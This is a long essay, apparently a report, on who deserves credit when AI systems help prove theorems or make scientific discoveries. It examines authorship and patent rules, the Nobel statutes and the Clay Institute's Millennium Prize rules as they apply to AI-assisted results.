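They also say that crediting an AI with a discovery doesn't make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes. They think the abilities that cognitivists insist on are useful even if discovery doesn't require them. Someone who can explain why a finding matters helps others decide whether to spend time on it, and credit for skilled work helps institutions decide which people to invest in. A prize serves some of the same purposes, but giving one to Claude wouldn't help a university decide whom to hire.

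### The community and its instruments

Another objection to saying "the AI discovered it" is that a single person or machine rarely makes a discovery alone. MIT Technology Review reported this view in September 2026, in an article about Anthropic's enzyme announcement. AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, but some critics think new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. According to a summary of the article, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), the article called narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few good ones legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. But when people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, the only possible answers are "breakthrough or bust".

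That is a fair complaint about the public argument over ART. Lucas Harrington, the biologist whose critical post spread widely, wants companies to set the bar high now so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism. His objection is different, because he evidently thinks an AI could one day deserve the word.

This view is harder to apply to mathematics because the field had so few instruments. Cutts writes that mathematicians are used to being telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is changing this. If Claude is the telescope, Alpöge is the astronomer and the discovery is his. But dozens of times, Claude did something like suggest where to look next, which a telescope does not do.

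If shared labour rules out crediting a machine, it also rules out crediting most individuals, which people who appeal to the community usually don't want. Yamanaka depended on decades of work by other biologists, and practically every laureate has depended on other people's work in the same way. Some people accept this conclusion. Terence Tao, in an interview that McBurnett quotes, said that mathematics is leaving its "heroic age" for an industrial one. Duede and Friedman also allow that the discoverer may always be a group, which sometimes includes an AI system. But anyone who still credits individuals needs another reason to exclude the machine.

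### Why companies name their systems

When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, it said that credit should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent both the system and real human work. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

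This argument about honesty is sound, because a person's name on the paper would mislead readers if no person had the idea. But OpenAI signs its papers "OpenAI", not with the model's name. A spokesperson told Konstantin Kakaes, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that one such paper was the work of everyone at the company. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, made the same point about the May 2026 result on Erdős's unit-distance problem. He objected when the blog named only the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. So OpenAI has said both that no human produced the mathematics and that all its employees did. These statements are consistent if the first is about the argument and the second is about the model that found it, but then the byline credits the people who built the model.

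Anthropic lists Claude as the author of some papers, while Google DeepMind's researchers still sign with their own names. The companies have similar technology, so the difference reflects policy more than who made the discoveries.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that companies use mathematical results to advertise their products and have a strong incentive to overstate what those products can do. Mills reported that OpenAI said it would not claim the million-dollar prize for Navier–Stokes and presented the proof as evidence of how fast its systems are improving. For a company of OpenAI's size, that evidence is worth far more than the prize. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim against the log, though it doesn't make the claim false.

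### What the rules for authors are for

Journals and publishers have already answered a similar question, whether an AI can be an author. Most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be one because it can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gives much the same reason. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. The mathematician Michael Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, points out in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on Silicon Reckoner, that OpenAI would therefore have to name people as authors to publish its August results in an ACM journal.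 A co-author of the declaration told Harris that taking all the responsibility and none of the credit was a clever political move.

Authorship rules exist so that readers know whom to ask about a mistake and whom to blame for fraud. This has little to do with who had the ideas, as a thought experiment in Computational Complexity shows. A professor writes a paper by email with a student, each contributing equally, then learns that the student was pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. The student should come off the paper, but it would feel strange for the professor to sign it alone. ChatGPT supplied the other half of the work, which meets the ACM's test of intellectual contribution, but it can't take responsibility for the paper, as the ACM also requires.

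Most of the reason for these rules doesn't apply to prizes. Prize committees usually wait until other scientists have confirmed a result, so they hardly need an author to vouch for it. They also don't seem to treat the prize as a guarantee that the result is correct. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine for his claim that a parasitic worm causes cancer in rats. The claim turned out to be wrong, but he is still listed as a laureate.

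David Holmes, another co-author of the declaration, told Kakaes that authorship has always meant several things at once. The author had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by an error, can answer questions, and deserves to be judged on the work. Some of these can be true of a machine, and the new preprint server Hexagon has begun to separate them. It requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the text they understand. A prize committee could use these disclosures more easily than a byline.

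### What patent law asks

US patent law also requires a human inventor. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. The patent office refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court agreed, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling left open whether people can patent things they invent with an AI's help.

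The patent office's 2024 guidance required a person to have made a significant contribution to the invention. In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance and said that AI systems are instruments, like laboratory equipment. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which in patent law means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

A patent is property, so someone must be able to own it, sign a declaration about it and defend it in court. These requirements don't matter for deciding who discovered something. But patents are also meant to encourage people to invent and to publish their inventions, and that purpose is relevant to prizes. Winning a prize won't make Claude work harder, but it might lead Anthropic to spend more on science.

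Patent law's idea of conception is more useful here than the inventorship rule based on it. Theorems can't be patented, but if the test were applied to the Riemann proof, Alpöge would fail it, because he had a definite idea of the strategy, or of much of it, but no complete idea of the proof. Claude would fail too, because the 2025 guidance treats it as an instrument that can't conceive anything. The proof would then have no inventor. In patent law, that only means the invention goes unpatented, but historians of mathematics will still have to give some account of who found the proof.

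### The candidates

Claude has a good claim to a share of the Riemann proof because it suggested at least one deciding step. OpenAI's model has an even stronger claim to the first Navier–Stokes proof, since agents did nearly all the work after the start. Harris reports in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* that Thomas Hales and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers regard an AI as the legitimate author of the unit-distance result. Gowers was more cautious in his July blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, where he wrote that nobody had credited a human with that solution and that nobody should, which leaves room for crediting no one.

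The developers' claim to credit is weaker than it was for AlphaFold. Jumper's team built its ideas about proteins into the network, whereas nobody at Anthropic built theta lifts into Claude. The blog Computational Complexity compares OpenAI's byline to that of the ATLAS Collaboration, whose nearly 3,000 members are listed at the end of its paper on the Higgs boson. But those physicists built their detector to look for particles like the Higgs. The blog also argues that a model becomes a tool once the company releases it, so an outsider who solves a problem with it, even with one prompt, needn't list OpenAI as a co-author. If that is right, the company gets credit for an unreleased model's results because no one else has access to the model, which is a poor reason to call the company a discoverer.

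Of all the claims to credit, the user's varies most from case to case. Another user would probably not have found Alpöge's approach to the Riemann proof. The user's claim is weakest for the unit-distance problem, where an AI wrote even the prompt, according to a comment on the blog Computational Complexity that cites OpenAI's paper. Choosing Navier–Stokes from a list of Millennium problems takes no insight either, though someone had to commit the money.

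Companies have most often neglected the claims of earlier mathematicians. The five experts who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also complained that the company had not properly credited the human work it builds on. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher argues that readers can't tell where the Navier–Stokes strategy came from, because the title page lists "OPENAI" as the only author. Buckmaster, by contrast, attributed the ideas behind his own work to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company's approach looks different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which may weaken their claim but doesn't affect that of the earlier mathematicians.

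Scientists normally cite the work they build on and keep the credit. Computational Complexity would apply the same rule to the work a model was trained on. This makes sense for general theory that a thousand papers use, but less for a strategy aimed at the same problem. In 2010 Grigori Perelman turned down the Millennium Prize for the Poincaré conjecture, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose programme he had completed, had contributed no less than he had. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are in roughly the position Hamilton was in.

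Gowers would also credit the person who explains a result, who isn't usually considered. If one person gets a language model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that mathematicians can learn from it, he thinks the second should get most of the credit. Tao has similarly urged mathematicians to value being first less and explanation more. Nobel committees have not always favored explanation, as the case of Penzias and Wilson shows.

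| Theory or rule | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes with a force |
|---|---|---|
| A discoverer must understand the finding | Nobody yet, with Alpöge closest | Nobody clearly; Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the strategy |
| A discoverer closes a gap | Alpöge and Claude together | OpenAI's model, using Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy |
| Communities discover, using tools | Number theorists, with Claude as a tool | Specialists in fluid equations, with OpenAI's model as a tool |
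| An author must be accountable | Alpöge | Whichever OpenAI staff vouch for the paper |
| An inventor must conceive the whole | Nobody | Nobody |
| Credit goes to whoever explains | Open | Open |

The gap account gives the most sensible answers about who discovered what, mainly because it can credit a machine and a person for different parts of the same result. Authorship and inventorship rules determine who can be held responsible and who can own something. Companies and critics are both wrong to treat those rules as evidence of who made a discovery.

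Gowers thinks the credit may go to nobody, because AI systems could read the literature, solve problems and formalise the proofs, leaving nothing for a person to take credit for. He says people may get used to theorems that don't belong to anyone, just as most stars have no name. He also suspects that AI will eventually explain its proofs better than people can, so his proposal to reward people who explain proofs might not last long.

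## What the prize rules allow

A prize needs a recipient, although Gowers can imagine theorems that belong to nobody. Prize rules limit who the recipient can be, and most were written when no machine was a plausible candidate. Even so, they are less restrictive than the usual summary, which is that only people can win.

### Nobel's will and the statutes

In his will, signed in November 1895, Alfred Nobel divided the yearly income from his fortune into five parts. He left one to "the person who shall have made the most important discovery or invention" in physics. The chemistry part is for a discovery or improvement, and the medicine part is only for a discovery. Nobel did not define "person".

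Read literally, the will also requires a single winner for each prize and work from the preceding year. Nobel's family opposed the prizes, and the institutions he had chosen to award them at first refused, according to *Alfred Nobel's will*, a page on the Nobel Prize website. After a settlement with some of the heirs in 1898, the Nobel Foundation's statutes interpreted both requirements loosely. They allowed prizes for older work whose significance had only recently become apparent, and they let two or three people share a prize. Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize in 1902, as Scientific American notes. By 2023, 70 of the 117 physics prizes had gone to two or three people.

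The statutes also let each prize-awarding institution decide whether its prize can go to an institution or association. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Special Regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* allow this, and organisations had won that prize 30 times by 2023. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the physics and chemistry prizes, has only ever chosen individuals, but it could decide otherwise. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could therefore win a physics prize without amending the Foundation's statutes, but their AI systems could not, because a program is neither a person nor an association.

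| Nobel rule | Does it exclude an AI? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes go to people, or to institutions if the awarding body allows it | Yes | A new kind of recipient in the statutes |
| At most three people may share a prize | No, but it limits how many developers or users can win | None |
| Work by someone who has died does not qualify | No, but the AI's human partners must still be alive | None |
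| A qualified person must nominate the work in writing | No | None |
| Written work must be in print or public in some other form | No, unless the owner keeps it secret | None |
| Experience or expert scrutiny must have shown that the work is outstandingly important | No | None |
| Winners receive a cheque, a diploma and a medal, and lecture if they can | Not outright | Someone to accept the money |

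Under the rule in the last row, the Foundation keeps the prize money if a winner has not cashed the cheque by the following October, so an AI without a bank account would receive only the medal and diploma.

Only the first rule excludes an AI outright, and the Foundation could change it. Any of the awarding institutions, their trustees or the Foundation's board can propose an amendment. The Academy of Sciences has two votes on it, and the other three institutions have one each. The board can adopt the amendment only if it gets at least three of these five votes, so the Academy and one other institution could in principle open the prizes to machines. They would have to argue that this still carries out Nobel's will, which would be harder to justify than raising the limit from one person to three. The limit of three may be even harder to remove, because the heirs insisted in 1898 that no prize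 be divided into more than three.

### From nomination to vote

The Academy's regulations, *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, describe how it chooses the winners in physics and chemistry. Each subject has a committee of five. In September the committees invite nominations from Academy members, past laureates in either subject, professors in the Nordic countries, and scientists they select elsewhere. Nominations must arrive before 1 February, with supporting evidence. The committees then have until the end of September to assess the candidates, with help from outside experts, and recommend winners. The Academy's members in each subject comment on the recommendation, and the whole Academy makes the final decision. The Academy has until mid-November to decide, but normally announces its choice in early October.

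Nobody can nominate themselves for a prize, but past laureates can nominate others. Hassabis could therefore nominate someone else for a discovery that Google DeepMind's AI had made.

The Foundation's statutes keep nominations and the committees' opinions secret for at least 50 years, and the Academy keeps no record of dissent. If someone nominated AlphaFold itself in 2024, outsiders won't find out before October 2074. They also can't know whether a committee has discussed how to treat a discovery made by a machine.

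Most laureates wait a long time for their prize. The physicist Santo Fortunato and colleagues reported in 2014 that, before 1940, about 11 percent of physics prizes, 15 percent of chemistry prizes and 24 percent of medicine prizes rewarded work more than 20 years old. Since 1985, the shares were 60, 52 and 45 percent, respectively.

The prize for AlphaFold 2 came in October 2024, less than four years after the CASP contest in late 2020. Francis Halzen, who won the 2026 physics prize for work on neutrinos from outer space, had a more typical wait. In the late 1980s, he began to argue for detecting neutrinos, tiny particles that pass through almost everything, with light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. His collaboration finished the detector, IceCube, in 2010 and reported the first high-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar system in 2013. His prize came 13 years after that discovery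 and more than 35 years after the idea.

It helped AlphaFold that CASP had tested it on unpublished structures and that biologists everywhere could use it immediately. The statutes accept either experience or expert scrutiny as evidence of importance, so a committee doesn't have to wait once the experts are convinced. A successful test can also end the wait abruptly. Peter Higgs published his prediction of a new particle in 1964 and won in 2013, 15 months after physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery.

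A new material from an AI might therefore win a prize quickly, while a new theory would have to wait for experimental confirmation, as any theory does. If the wait is 20 years, an AI would have to make its discovery by 2030, the year in Rodriques's forecast, to win a prize by 2050. The developer would probably have retired the model long before then. Kitano and King sensibly chose a Nobel-level discovery, rather than the award itself, as the goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge.

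### A few names for the work of thousands

Nobel committees have already chosen a few winners for work that nobody could have done alone. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves, ripples in space from two colliding black holes. More than a thousand people signed the paper, and the 2017 physics prize went to three of them, Rainer Weiss, Barry Barish and Kip Thorne. Ronald Drever, who founded the project with Weiss and Thorne, died seven months before the announcement, so he could not win.

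The Higgs prize left out even more people. Six theorists published the underlying idea in 1964, in three separate papers. One of them, Robert Brout, died in 2011, and the committee chose two of the other five, François Englert and Higgs. Thousands of physicists on CERN's ATLAS and CMS experiments found the particle, and none of them shared the prize. The 2021 AlphaFold paper has 34 authors, 19 of them marked as equal contributors, and two of those 19 won a Nobel Prize.

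The Breakthrough Prize, which technology billionaires founded in 2012, can go to more than three people. In 2016 it gave $3 million for the detection of gravitational waves. Drever, Thorne and Weiss shared $1 million, and 1,012 other contributors split the rest equally, receiving just under $2,000 each. This is fairer to the people who did the work, but outsiders can learn very little from it about who had the ideas.

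A Nobel committee could give the prize to the people whose judgement made a discovery possible and name the AI in the citation. The Higgs prize was handled similarly: it went to two theorists, but its citation names ATLAS and CMS as the experiments that confirmed the prediction. This would require no rule change, and it would work quite well for a discovery in physics or chemistry that came about as the Riemann proof did, with one person finding the starting point.

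The rules would work badly if the deciding human contribution was a single prompt, because the person who typed it would have done too little. Hundreds or thousands of people help to build a large language model, and the committee might have no good reason to pick any three of them. It could honour the company instead, but that would break with more than a century of practice. The statutes also let the Academy hold back the money for a year and then add it to the Foundation's funds if no work that year is important enough, but not if the most important work has no suitable winner.

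### The Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute already faces this question. In 2000 it offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, and in 2026 AI systems did much or nearly all of the work of solving two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

Under its current rules, which its board approved in 2018 (*Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept solutions sent to it, reasoning that a plausible one will be "effectively unmissable". A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with named editors and a published refereeing process. The institute may relax these conditions if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. At least two years must then pass, during which the solution has to survive rigorous examination and win general acceptance among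 mathematicians around the world. The institute judges acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards that the solution leads to. If it then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area.

OpenAI's decision not to claim the Navier–Stokes prize therefore changes little, though the company could refuse an award as Perelman did. Even Perelman's prize came more than seven years after he put his proof online, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

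The two years have probably not begun for the Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted the proof as code on his personal website. The website has no referees, and at 17 million lines the code is too long for a person to referee for a journal. Someone will have to find a much shorter proof or persuade the institute to relax its conditions before the two years can start.

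### Correctness and understanding

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Navier–Stokes result on 11 September. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's own process as deliberately unhurried. The institute also hoped for "waves of new human understanding". Its second statement, the *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), addressed the Riemann hypothesis on 4 December. It called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said the path from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it devised the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintains that the principles behind them remain valid and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

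The prize rules require general acceptance and don't mention understanding. For a conventional proof, the two are nearly the same, because mathematicians accept a long argument only after some of them have followed it. Lean lets them accept a proof that they have not followed. Mathematicians accepted within about a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although the proof's own discoverer could not explain large parts of it. The proof already has general acceptance if that means agreement that the theorem is true. If mathematicians must also follow the argument, acceptance could take a long time and will depend on human readers working through the proof or on a much better explanation.

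The institute can choose the second meaning, since it alone interprets its rules. That choice also fits its hope that the problems would lead people to new structures and methods. The two-year wait originally gave experts time to find mistakes, which a formal proof makes almost unnecessary. If the wait is now meant to give people time to understand the proof, the prize will depend on the work of those who explain it, and the rules don't clearly provide for paying them. Gowers's suggestion that explainers deserve most of the credit would solve this, but the institute would have to count an explanation as part of the solution.

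Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC in early December that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and said, "We haven't decided" (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

### What Clay still has to settle

Under the institute's rules, any "person" except its own insiders may be eligible. An AI program is neither a human nor a legal person, but American law often counts companies as persons, so OpenAI might qualify. However, the rules also allow an award to a solver's heirs, which suggests they were written with humans in mind.

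The institute must also pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may mention the earlier work in the citation or recommend including its author in the award. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because their programme led to the success and an AI can't receive the prize. That would be good in many ways, because it would reward the people who came up with the strategy. However, the clause is meant for adding a winner, and it is less clear that the institute could leave the solver out.

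Under the same clause, if Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends crucially on the October result from OpenAI's model, the "author of prior work" is either a machine or the company that signed the paper.

Navier–Stokes also has two solutions, OpenAI's with an outside force and a later one by Alpöge and Buckmaster without it. The institute could decide that the first meets the official description and consider no others, or it could divide the prize among several solvers, but only Alpöge and Buckmaster are clearly people. A dispute over whether OpenAI's models had learned from other mathematicians' private work, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, makes attribution even harder.

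If the institute can't decide who deserves credit, it may withhold the prize. After two more years, it can reopen the question if new information appears. It doesn't have to explain its decision, and its deliberations stay private for 50 years unless its governing bodies agree to release them. For the Riemann hypothesis, withholding the prize would be the easiest decision to defend under the rules, but it would probably be the least satisfying to mathematicians.

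### Other prizes

Other major awards also go to people, but their limits differ.

| Prize | Who wins it | Effect on discoveries made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fields Medal | Two to four mathematicians under 40, every four years | The 2026 medals came in July, before the autumn's proofs, so the next chance is 2030 |
| Abel Prize | One mathematician, or several for closely related work | No age limit, so it could reward people whose earlier ideas an AI used |
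| Breakthrough Prize | Any number of people, including whole collaborations | Could include a model's developers and users together |
| Turing Award | Computer scientists, for contributions of lasting importance | Suits those who build AI, such as Hinton, who shared the 2018 award |

The Breakthrough Prize would be the easiest to adapt, because it can honour a long list of contributors without ranking them. The Fields Medal would be the hardest, because it is meant partly to encourage further work, and a committee would have to estimate what a young mathematician can do from results that depended on an AI model.

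Even Springer Nature's AI for Discovery Award goes to people. The first one, in November 2026, went to four of them.

### Changing the rules, or adding a prize

People complained about the Nobel rules long before AI was a candidate. Agence Science-Presse's *4 limites des Nobel de science* (2019) examined the recurring criticism that the prizes are anachronistic and badly suited to how scientists now work. Critics usually object to the limit of three winners per prize. AI makes that limit look worse, since a large model has more builders than most papers have authors.

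The best reason to let an AI win is accuracy. If a machine makes the most important discovery of the year but only people can win, the committee has to overstate a person's contribution or pass over the discovery. If this happened often enough, the list of laureates would no longer be a record of the most important science.

The case against giving an AI a prize is stronger at present. A prize can't encourage a machine, and the main effect of giving one to Claude would be publicity for Anthropic. It's also unclear what would win, since Claude is the name of a series of models, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from 10,000 agents running on a model that the public couldn't use. The accuracy problem has a simpler solution, which is to name the machine in the citation without making it a laureate. That would fail only for a discovery to which no person made a prize-worthy contribution,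 and there hasn't yet been one in a Nobel field.

A separate prize for machines has a precedent. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first computer to beat the reigning world chess champion. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the three people who built it received the money. The prize worked because everyone could see whether a machine had met the condition. Discovery has no such condition outside mathematics, where problems are now being solved so quickly that a prize for solving one would soon have dozens of claimants, most of them from a few companies. The money would hardly motivate these companies either, since the Navier–Stokes run alone cost at least ten times the value of a Millennium Prize, according to the estimate in Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

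Unlike existing prizes, a new prize could require a complete log of what people and machines did, a question chosen in advance by outsiders, and confirmation by an independent laboratory. Companies that want the publicity would then have a reason to publish records they now keep private. That seems a better argument for a separate prize than fairness to machines.

The Nobel committees could get part of the same benefit without amending any rules. The Foundation's statutes already call for nominations to come with supporting documents and let each awarding institution decide how people submit them. In the invitations it sends next September, the Academy could ask nominators to describe what any AI contributed and to attach the log if there is one.
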